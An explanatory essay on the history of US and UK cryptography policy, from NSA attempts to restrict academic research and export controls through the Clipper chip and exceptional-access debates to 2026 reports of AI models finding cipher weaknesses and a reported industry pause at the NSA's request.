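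In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the NSF and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control of cryptography. They dropped the claim when an NSF official answered that his lawyers had found no directive covering research. He agreed to send the NSA relevant proposals for comment, but refused to accept secret reviews such as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why".

Reviewing proposals was of limited use because the NSA could not always tell where the research would lead. It had approved the NSF grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA account quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine, Rivest's proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat".

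Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper had already angered the NSA. The agency accepted that the two had used no secret material, but it regarded their technique as classified. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published some of Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. Meyer warned that publishing papers on cryptography, or presenting them where foreigners could learn from them, might break arms export rules. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

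The agency denied that it was behind the letter. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. Whoever was behind it, the letter led MIT's lawyers to advise Rivest to stop mailing out copies of the RSA paper, which 7,000 people had requested, and he stopped for a time.

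Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he and his students could still present their work. Schwartz found that the two sets of rules on classified information, a presidential order and the Atomic Energy Act, did not seem to prevent publication of unclassified research on cryptography. The remaining danger was the Arms Export Control Act, which could be read broadly enough to count a public talk as an export, but a prosecution on that basis might not survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Schwartz concluded that publication was legal. According to Hellman, he added that Stanford would defend the researchers in court but could not go to jail for them.

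Schwartz advised against letting the two students, Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, because a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. In October 1977 they stood on the stage while Hellman presented the papers, and the government took no action.

By August 1978 the Justice Department had taken a similar view, advising that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. An appeals court had recently upheld controls on technical data about missile parts, but the department thought a blueprint for military equipment was different from an idea. No court had ruled on cryptography itself, so researchers still faced some legal risk.

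### Secrecy orders on inventions

The government had a firmer legal basis when an inventor applied for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if the head of a defence agency was of the opinion that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the patent office had to impose a secrecy order and could not lift it until the agency agreed. The House committee found that no court had reviewed whether such an order was appropriate. Inventors could claim compensation, but they had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders.

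In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied through a foundation for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the patent office ordered Davida not to disclose the device's principles to anyone except federal agents, and said he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he did. The office gave no reason or end date and did not say how to appeal. Carl Nicolai and fellow engineers in Seattle received a similar order on a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell.

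Both cases caused a public outcry. The government withdrew the order on Davida's device in June 1978 and the one on the scrambler that October. As far as the public record shows, the NSA then again used such orders rarely. In 1980 it had seven in force. Four covered machines by William Friedman, a government cryptologist who had retired in 1955, two covered other inventions of the 1930s, and the seventh dated from 1967.

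The law applied only to people who wanted a patent, so it did not cover a mathematician who published a method without seeking one. Secrecy orders therefore gave independent inventors a reason to publish first, which was the opposite of what the NSA wanted. The government never applied for patents on its own most important cipher machines, so they needed no secrecy orders.

### Inman's voluntary review

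Inman had become director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote his letter. He did not understand why academics cared about cryptography, because he believed that the main customers were governments and the only others were drug dealers. He went to California to ask the researchers, who told him that businesses were starting to connect their computers and would need protection that the government was not going to provide.

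Inman was still worried that foreign governments would adopt ciphers the NSA could not read. An internal panel gave him three options: do nothing, ask Congress for new powers, or seek voluntary cooperation. He first tried to get a law that would restrict cryptographic research much as the Atomic Energy Act restricted nuclear research. According to the NSA's history, the bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control over academic work.

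In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a group of nine, mostly mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, that included the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review of cryptography papers, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was needed. In early 1981 they recommended a trial in which authors could send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or follow the advice.

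The NSA's case for restricting research was stronger than its early clumsiness suggested. A paper on breaking a type of cipher might prompt a foreign government to stop using that type, and a paper on designing ciphers might reveal how American ones worked, which stayed in service for decades. Wallerstein reported in 1982 that some equipment in use dated from soon after the Second World War, while the NSA was designing replacements to last until 2030.

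Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory. He also argued that weak commercial encryption was a greater danger than published research. Landau illustrates that danger with the Soviet Union's record purchases of American grain in 1972 and 1973, which drew on information from tapped calls to the Department of Agriculture. Davida thought the NSA should protect its position by staying ahead of everyone else.

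The scheme led to very few changes. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers by 1982. The NSA thought two of them had implications for national security, and it settled both cases with the authors. Landau gives the total as 35 and says the NSA suggested "minor changes" to two. Researchers were publishing fewer than 100 cryptography papers a year, so the agency probably saw at least a third of them.

Those figures cannot show whether the review prevented any harm. An author who expected trouble could choose not to submit the paper. The NSA worried less about typical papers than about a single "blockbuster" that might be published, and reviewing 44 harmless papers does little to prevent that.

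The NSA could also influence research through funding. In 1980 it told the NSF that publishing the likely results of new projects by Adleman and Rivest would seriously damage national security, and offered to discuss funding them itself. Adleman feared that the NSA would classify his work. The NSF eventually paid for both projects, but Adleman had to report any result that might need to be secret and wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT negotiated different wording for Rivest, pointing out that it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts.

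The agency had more success with the products people used. In the 1970s it pressed IBM to shorten the key in the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for banks and businesses, from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56 bits, which left 256 times fewer keys to search than 64 bits. Inman later explained that the aim was to protect people and companies against competitors, but not against a country with a serious code-breaking effort.

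Prepublication review continued for about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Wallerstein had listed the conditions that made it workable, including a field of a few dozen people who mostly knew one another and an agency that understood their work. The field stopped being small and close-knit as companies and universities around the world took up the subject.

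Inman also said that foreign governments had adopted the new methods more slowly than he had feared, so the damage to intelligence was smaller. By 2014 he was more worried about thefts such as the one of F-35 fighter jet designs. He said that in hindsight he would have asked how soon the researchers could make their systems available. Hellman also had regrets, about his motives rather than his predictions. He thought that in the heat of the dispute he had followed his ego instead of working out what was right.

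### Code-breaking by AI

The dispute of 2026 concerns breaking ciphers rather than making them. On 28 July the AI company Anthropic published two results that its model Claude Mythos Preview had produced with little human help. Cryptographers have always tried to break one another's ciphers, because they trust ciphers that survive such attempts. But according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), AI models could not break even the simplest ciphers a year earlier.

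The first result concerned HAWK, a digital signature method that is a candidate in a competition run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American technical standards. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the model found, in about 60 hours, a weakness that halves the effective length of its keys. For the smallest version, this reduced the work of recovering a key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break. Doubling the key length would restore the intended security but remove much of HAWK's appeal.

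The second result concerned a weakened form of AES. The full 128-bit cipher repeats a scrambling step ten times, and researchers study versions with fewer repetitions to measure its security margin. The model improved the best known attack on a seven-step version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker would still need the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which at a trillion messages a second would take more than 90 times the age of the universe.

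Neither finding affected any system in use. It was more worrying that each cost only about $100,000 and that the people guiding the model were not specialists in the relevant cryptography.

Checking the work was harder. Two researchers spent nearly a month satisfying themselves that the AES result was correct, although the HAWK result was easy to test because the program either recovers a key or it doesn't. The cryptographer Matthew Green makes the same distinction in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) and adds that a computer-checked proof helps only if an expert confirms that it proves the right statement.

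Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave the US government and some companies advance copies, and published both papers in full. Publishing was an easy decision because nobody relied on the broken versions. The company also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in a system already in use.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration and the leading AI companies had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

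On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, encryption and signature methods designed to resist attack by quantum computers. The agency cited disclosures by AI companies and progress in quantum computing. A separate government statement said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

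Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. These flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and NIST's post-quantum standards do not share them. The companies had reported them to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

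Outsiders cannot tell from this how serious the weaknesses are, because "not an immediate threat" could describe a flaw that would take a year to exploit or one that would take a century. But the two companies made their discoveries separately, which is some evidence that other groups with similar models would soon find such weaknesses too.

### Was there a pause?

The Information, a technology news site, first reported on 30 November that OpenAI had paused work that might lead to breakthroughs in cryptography. On 3 December The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused such work at the NSA's request. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies agreed.

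The most detailed account is a Reuters story, reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two anonymous sources said all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. They said Google had nearly stopped its work in November, and one of them said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. Google, Anthropic and the NSA did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred it to the joint statement, in which the companies announced no pause.

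On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The agency described its work with the companies as protecting them from foreign spies. An agency could ask for a pause in one sensitive field and still believe it was not slowing technology in general. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to confirming that the government was involved in such decisions. He told a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide that it should settle "who sees what when".

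The argument for a pause is that no one can steal knowledge of a weakness from a company that has not found it. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China might take the companies' work and use it to break encryption.

The argument against a pause is that other people will find the weakness anyway. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. That comparison probably overstates the loss, because Anthropic could still improve its models in other ways and return to cryptography later. Still, it suggests that a pause could gain months at most.

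### The rules under consideration

Geo News reports that the NSA is considering three kinds of rules. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would be the first to see any significant code-breaking result. Companies would have to limit their commercial customers' use of AI to find weaknesses in ciphers. The agency has shown the proposals to the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

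Clearances would cause trouble for companies that employ foreign experts, who would need exemptions or would have to leave the work to Americans. One of the Reuters sources said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own results if the government classified the work. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, predicted that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead.

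Giving the government a first look is easier to justify, since it has its own systems to protect. But the NSA also breaks codes, so if it learns of a weakness before anyone else, it can help repair the affected systems or secretly use the weakness against foreign targets, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it had done. In this case the agency issued a public warning, and did so sooner than the companies expected, according to VandeHei.

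The government's position differs in several ways from the one Inman faced.

| | Late 1970s and 1980s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feared capability | Making codes the NSA could not break | Breaking codes that everyone uses |
| Who had the knowledge | A few dozen researchers, many at universities | A few companies with unreleased models |
| What they wanted to do | Publish it | Report it and keep the methods private |
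| Legal means | Export rules of doubtful constitutionality, patent secrecy, conditions on grants | Unclear, with requests the only means reported so far |

Research is easier to restrict at the AI companies than it was at the universities. Hellman's career depended on publishing, and he could reach the whole field with one talk. An AI company earns money by selling access to models, so it loses little by keeping a result about ciphers to itself. It can also control who uses an unreleased model. This advantage will last only until other developers' models are as capable, and the $100,000 cost of each July result would not deter a foreign government.

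The law matters less when the people with the knowledge cooperate with the government. The First Amendment protected Hellman in 1977 because he was determined to speak. If a company agrees to stay silent, no case reaches the courts, even if the government would have lost. Companies may also have reasons to agree that have nothing to do with cryptography. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

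If the companies refused, the government might be in much the same position as Inman, because Congress has never passed an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for cryptography. Reuters notes that officials have often required clearances for sensitive government work but rarely to restrict theoretical science. A compulsory rule would be the strictest American limit on cryptographic technology since the export controls of the 1990s. It might also protect researchers less than the voluntary scheme of 1981, which offered them explanations and an appeals panel. Nobody has reported similar provisions in the new proposals.

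### Replacing the weak ciphers

Both the NSA and the companies want people to stop using the vulnerable methods, which would make the secrets much less dangerous. This is a substitution like the one that replaced CFCs. A bank needs to prove its identity and keep its customers' data private, and it can use any mathematical problem that makes that possible. If one problem turns out to be easier than people thought, engineers can switch to another and leave researchers free to study both.

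The move to new public-key methods was already under way because a large quantum computer could break RSA and the other common ones. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, because people are choosing new methods anyway and can learn which ones deserve trust. His one exception is that AI might undermine all the hard problems that public-key cryptography could depend on.

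The burden looks tolerable for most users. A signature under one of the new standards is at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older kind, which is a nuisance for small devices but hardly noticeable on a phone. Finding and updating every system that uses the old methods is the slow part. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their migration in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that American national security systems face a deadline of 1 January 2027 under existing rules.

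An example with invented numbers shows why the speed of migration matters. Suppose an adversary has a 20% chance each year of discovering a serious weakness, and migration takes five years. The chance of a discovery before migration is complete is 67%. Restrictions on research that halved the yearly chance would lower this to 41%, while completing migration within a year, with research continuing as before, would lower it to 20%. Restrictions are more useful when migration cannot go any faster, as with satellites and industrial machines that are hard to update.

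Replacing a cipher has some of the same limits as replacing CFCs. Old gas stays in the air for decades after the factories close, and a spy who has recorded encrypted messages can keep them until someone breaks the cipher. New software can't protect those messages. The replacement can also have its own flaw, as HFCs did. According to Anthropic, researchers completely broke SIKE, an earlier candidate in NIST's competition, in an hour on a laptop. Otto therefore puts more weight on agility, the ability to change ciphers quickly, than on trust in any one cipher.

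Migration also does not reduce the hazard that worried Inman. If the new ciphers work as intended, they will protect a smuggler's messages as well as a bank's, and they will be at least as hard for the police to break as the old ones.

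## Cryptography: export limits and demands for access

The American government could not stop mathematicians from publishing strong ciphers, but it had much clearer power over companies that sold them abroad. Until the late 1990s it let companies export weak encryption easily and most strong encryption only with a licence. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which offered the public strong encryption that the police could decrypt. It had largely given up both policies by 2000. The police still wanted access to encrypted data, however, and European governments have since made similar demands.

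### Encryption as a munition

American law put encryption products on the Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles. Companies needed a licence to export anything on the list from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA. Under a 1992 deal with the software industry, products that used either of two approved ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits got a quick review and then moved to the Commerce Department's list of ordinary dual-use goods. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), most products with longer keys were still on the Munitions List in 1996. Banks, though, could usually get a licence for the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES).

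The export rules did not limit what companies could sell inside the United States. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered Americans 128-bit keys and everyone else 40-bit keys. But producing two versions was a nuisance, and some companies sold only the weak one. Vermeer (2024) concludes in the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that the rules also slowed the use of encryption within the United States.

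### What 16 bits are worth

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key is only 16 bits longer but has 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many.

In January 1997 RSA Data Security offered prizes for breaking messages encrypted with keys of different lengths. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found the 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 university computers, which together tried 100 billion keys an hour. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key would have taken 11 hours, and trying every 56-bit key would have taken 82 years.

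Volunteers who had linked tens of thousands of computers over the internet won the 56-bit prize that June, after trying about a quarter of the keys in 96 days. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, won a later contest in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000 and tried about 90 billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 90 billion a second |
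|---|---|---|
| 40 bits (easy to export) | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits (DES) | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 6.5 years |
| 80 bits (Clipper) | 1.2 trillion trillion | 430,000 years |
| 128 bits (Netscape's American version) | 340 trillion trillion trillion | 120 billion billion years |

On average, a search finds the key about halfway through. The NSA presumably had faster machines than a campaign group did, so it could easily find a 40-bit key within seconds. But the limit made keys easier for everyone else to find too, and computers were getting faster every year. By 1997, a student could find a 40-bit key in an afternoon.

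### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that encrypted calls with DES, the first such product from a major company. Officials feared that a mass market in these phones would make wiretaps useless. On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, a chip that used Skipjack, a stronger cipher with 80-bit keys. Under the plan, a spare key would be kept for the authorities, an arrangement called key escrow. The NSA had designed Skipjack, and the government kept the cipher's details secret.

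The chip was an attempt at redesign. If it had worked, callers would have kept their protection against thieves and foreign spies, and criminals would have lost theirs against the police. It was meant to work like this:

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent key. The government split that key into two pieces and gave one to NIST, the standards agency, and the other to the Treasury Department.
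2. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a new key for that conversation.
3. Each chip then sent a 128-bit block of data. It contained the conversation's key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key, as well as the serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors or tampering.
4. Police with a warrant could record the call, unlock the block with a key common to all the chips, and read the serial number. They would then ask both agencies for their pieces, rebuild the chip's permanent key and use it to recover the key for the conversation.

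Splitting the key protected callers against one dishonest official. If a chip's key were 1011, the first agency might get a random number such as 0110. The second would then get 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the first agency's number differ. Neither number reveals the key by itself, but anyone with both can work it out.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way to forge the block that carried the key for the police. A receiving chip would decrypt a call only if the block's checksum was right. But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 values, so about one in every 65,536 random blocks would pass. Blaze's program generated random blocks until the chip accepted one. Each attempt on a prototype card took 38 milliseconds, so a forgery took about 42 minutes on average. The user could then send messages encrypted with Skipjack, and the police would find random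 data instead of the key.

Few people would wait 42 minutes before making a phone call, though they might before sending an email. Blaze also described a faster trick for two people who had both modified their equipment. A longer checksum would have prevented the forgery. The flaw did not help anyone eavesdrop on honest users. An NSA official responded that people who wanted to avoid the police would probably choose something simpler, which played down the flaw but conceded that the scheme was easy to avoid.

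### Why nobody bought it

The National Research Council reports that virtually all the written comments NIST received opposed the standard. NIST adopted it anyway in February 1994, as a voluntary standard. AT&T put the chip in its phone, but the Justice Department was the only significant buyer.

Ordinary customers who bought a phone with the Clipper chip would have paid for a feature that could only be used against them. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy one, because two American agencies held the keys. Many cryptographers distrusted the chip's cipher because they were not allowed to examine it. Criminals could buy other encryption, so the chip would have helped the police only if it became so common that people used it without thinking, or if Congress banned the alternatives.

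Spare keys were more acceptable when the buyer controlled the data. In 1995 the Defense Department's new message system called for 750,000 encryption cards that used Skipjack. An employer may well want to read the files of someone who has resigned or died, but few need a government agency to keep the key.

The government then tried to make escrow a condition of export. In 1995 it offered easier licensing for software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved third party held a copy of the key. Lotus, a software company, negotiated a different compromise in 1996. The export version of its Notes email program used 64-bit keys but sent 24 of the bits in a form that the NSA could read. The NSA had to search for only the remaining 40 bits, while anyone else had about 17 million times as much work. In 1997 a Swedish newspaper reported that members of Sweden's parliament had been using the program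 without knowing that the NSA could read part of each key.

### How the export controls ended

The export controls were hard to enforce from the start because anyone can copy software. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and people soon posted it on the internet and copied it abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for almost three years for exporting a munition without a licence. They dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges or explaining why.

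US export rules treated printed text differently from software. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and anyone could legally mail it overseas. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed pages of a newer version and turned them back into a working program. In another case, the State Department allowed exports of a cryptography textbook but not of a floppy disk containing the code printed in it.

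Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged this distinction in court after the State Department ruled that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption method and its source code. In 1996 a federal judge decided that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and then that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals court panel agreed in 1999. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before it could, so the case ended without a binding decision from the appeals court. In 2000 another appeals court also held, in a law professor's lawsuit, that the First Amendment protects source code.

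In 1996 a National Research Council committee weakened the official argument for the controls. Most of its members had security clearances and had heard the secret evidence, but the committee concluded that the public could debate the subject sensibly without it. It also found that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Vermeer calls the committee's report the beginning of the end of the controls.

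Business pressure for looser export rules was growing too. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), by Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Unlike the CFC producers, American software companies did not control the supply, so a foreign bank that could not buy strong encryption from them could buy it elsewhere. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the rules.

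| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1996 | The Commerce Department took over commercial encryption. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add key recovery, a form of escrow, within two years. |
| Late 1998 | Companies no longer had to make that promise for 56-bit products, and could sell stronger ones to banks, insurers and some other businesses. |
| January 2000 | Companies could export retail products with any key length after one technical review, except to embargoed countries. Programmers could post public source code if they notified the government. |

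The lawsuits and the commercial pressure came at the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The final rules freed both published source code and finished products for export, and the products were worth much more to the industry. The courts could have protected the source code but might not have protected the products.

Some export controls remain. American companies have to classify encryption products, report on some of them and submit certain kinds for review. They need licences to sell to embargoed countries and to some foreign government customers. About 40 countries coordinate their export lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which, like the nuclear suppliers' guidelines, depends on each member's own laws. The Wassenaar list still covers encryption with symmetric keys longer than 56 bits but exempts most products sold to the general public.

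### The weak ciphers left behind

The controls caused security problems long after they ended, because programmers had built the weak options into software and never removed them. When a browser connects to a website, the two computers first agree on which cipher to use. During the 1990s many servers supported an "export-grade" option, limited to 512-bit RSA keys, for foreign browsers. Some servers still supported it in 2015.

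In March 2015 researchers announced the FREAK attack. An attacker who controlled part of the connection, such as a café's wireless network, could change the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server would reply with a 512-bit key, and a bug made many browsers accept it even though they had not requested it. The attacker could factor the key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing power. Many servers used the same key for days or longer, so the attacker could then use the factored key to impersonate the site or read visitors' traffic.

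Scans by the University of Michigan indicated that 26.3% of all servers offering encrypted web connections were vulnerable when the researchers announced the attack. The figure was 36.7% among servers with certificates that browsers trusted, and about a tenth among the million most popular websites.

Two months later David Adrian and colleagues described a similar attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). Logjam used the export-grade version of the Diffie–Hellman method for agreeing on a key, and affected 8.4% of the million most popular websites. About 82% of the vulnerable servers relied on the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations on that number, the researchers could break any connection that used it in about a minute. DROWN, an attack announced in 2016, also used export-grade ciphers and affected about a third of servers.

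These figures are for vulnerable servers, and nobody has shown that criminals used FREAK or Logjam on a large scale. Careless software maintenance was also partly to blame, since programmers had 15 years to remove the old options. But they would have had much less to remove without the export rules.

Vermeer gives a more recent example. In 2023, researchers found export-related weaknesses in a radio standard used by police and emergency services. One of its ciphers appeared to have an 80-bit key but secretly reduced it to 32 bits. That leaves 4.3 billion possible keys, which a machine as fast as the one built in 1998 could try in a twentieth of a second.

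### What the delay gained

Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users still got it. Intelligence agencies were probably most worried about those users. It is harder to know what the agencies learned from everyone else, because they rarely publish their successes.

Indirect evidence suggests that weak foreign encryption was extremely valuable to intelligence agencies. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than 100 governments. According to a CIA history that *The Washington Post* obtained in 2020, these machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that American code-breakers read in the 1980s. Export controls did not cause this, but the case shows that even governments often used whatever encryption they could easily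 buy.

Evidence about the police is better, because American courts publish an annual Wiretap Report. Since 2000 the report has included the number of wiretaps in which officers encountered encryption and the number in which they could not get around it.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Encryption encountered | Could not decrypt | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,190 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
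| 2013 | 3,576 | 41 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2016 | 3,168 | 125 | 101 | 3% |
| 2020 | 2,377 | 398 | 383 | 16% |

When the United States lifted most of its export controls in 2000, encryption was hardly affecting wiretaps. PGP had been free for nine years, but few of the people under investigation seem to have used it. The number of wiretaps that encountered encryption rose sharply only after popular messaging services switched on strong encryption for everyone, as WhatsApp did in 2016. Evidently, far more people use encryption when it is on by default than when they have to seek it out. This supports the case for the export controls, which discouraged companies from building strong encryption into ordinary products. However, encryption was also slow and inconvenient in the 1990s, and most customers did not ask for it, so companies might have delayed anyway.

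The figures probably understate the problem in recent years, because police have little reason to seek permission for a wiretap they know will be useless, and the report does not cover locked phones. But an investigation can still succeed when a wiretap is blocked, since officers may learn who called whom or find the same messages on someone else's device. Official claims about phones also deserve caution. The FBI said repeatedly that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 devices in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many more than once. *The Washington Post* reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

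Police can sometimes break into an encrypted system that has no built-in access for them. In 2020 French and Dutch officers hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals. Europol, the European Union's police agency, later counted 6,558 arrests worldwide as a result. Such operations are expensive, and they often depend on security flaws that the police leave unrepaired, which can expose other users.

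### Keys under doormats

By 2015 American and British officials were again asking for exceptional access, a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data without the user's cooperation. Fifteen computer security specialists responded that July with *Keys Under Doormats*. They included Diffie and Rivest, who had helped invent public-key cryptography, as well as Blaze and Landau.

The specialists made three main objections. Exceptional access would reverse good practice, since well-designed systems now delete the key to each conversation as soon as it ends, so that someone who breaks in later cannot read old messages. It would also make systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws, as Clipper had shown. Finally, whoever held the spare keys would be a major target for attackers. They also asked which governments would get access, since a company that gave it to Britain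 would find it hard to refuse China.

Wiretapping systems have already given attackers this kind of opportunity. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the interception software in Vodafone's Greek network to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, Chinese hackers broke into several American phone companies and reportedly reached the systems that handled court-ordered wiretaps. American officials then advised people at high risk to use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message.

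The disagreement is largely about how likely a disaster is. Suppose a service has 100 million users and the police need to read 10,000 accounts a year. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the master key to every account, an average of a million accounts would be exposed a year, or 100 for every one the police needed. If the chance is one in a million, the average is only 100 accounts. Engineers cannot measure such small probabilities in a system that nobody has built, and attackers would try much harder to break into it than into most systems.

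Supporters of exceptional access reply that companies already protect secrets this valuable. Apple, for example, has keys that approve software updates, and anyone who stole them could take over millions of phones. Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, proposed in 2018 that phone makers keep a similar key in a vault. Each phone would store its passcode encrypted so that only the manufacturer could read it. To unlock a seized phone, police with a warrant would have to send the manufacturer the encrypted passcode. Unlocking the phone this way would permanently disable it, so the owner would know.

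Ozzie's plan is much safer than a key that works at a distance, because a thief would need each phone as well as the master key, but it would not help with live messages. Critics point out that a company approves updates only occasionally, whereas it might receive thousands of police requests a year from many countries, so more employees would need to use the vault and more officials would have a chance to forge a warrant.

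Two technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence service, suggested a different approach in a 2018 essay. Ian Levy, of its National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson proposed that a messaging company secretly add the police to a suspect's conversation as an extra participant. The encryption would not change, but the app would have to hide the police from the people talking. Opponents replied that users could then never trust the app to tell them who was listening. According to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), Levy and Robinson also argued that the details of any such scheme would probably become public, and that criminals would not simply move to another service. The wiretap figures give the second claim some support, at least for criminals who never think much about encryption.

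### Britain's order to Apple

Britain has gone further than the United States in demanding access. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can issue a "technical capability notice" requiring a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. The company is not allowed to reveal that it has received one.

Apple normally holds the keys to most data that customers store in iCloud and can decrypt it if a court requires. In 2022 it introduced an optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, that keeps the keys for backups, photos and most other files on the user's own devices. In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Britain had ordered Apple to maintain access to any iCloud data worldwide. Apple stopped offering the feature to new British customers later that month, and brought a case against the government.

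The British government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. News organisations, campaign groups and five members of the US Congress objected, according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such claims. In April 2025 the tribunal refused to keep secret who was involved. Britain appeared to back down under pressure from Washington. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data.

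Britain reportedly issued a second notice that September. *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, a timeline by Privacy International, a campaign group with its own case before the tribunal, describes the new notice as aimed at British users. Apple's first case ended because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed another in July 2026.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), had to decide whether confirming this would damage national security. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, they inferred that the government had authorised the briefings behind some of the newspaper reports, so confirmation would tell hostile readers little new. They agreed to keep the notice's contents secret. They have not yet considered whether the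 notice is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing on that in the first half of 2027.

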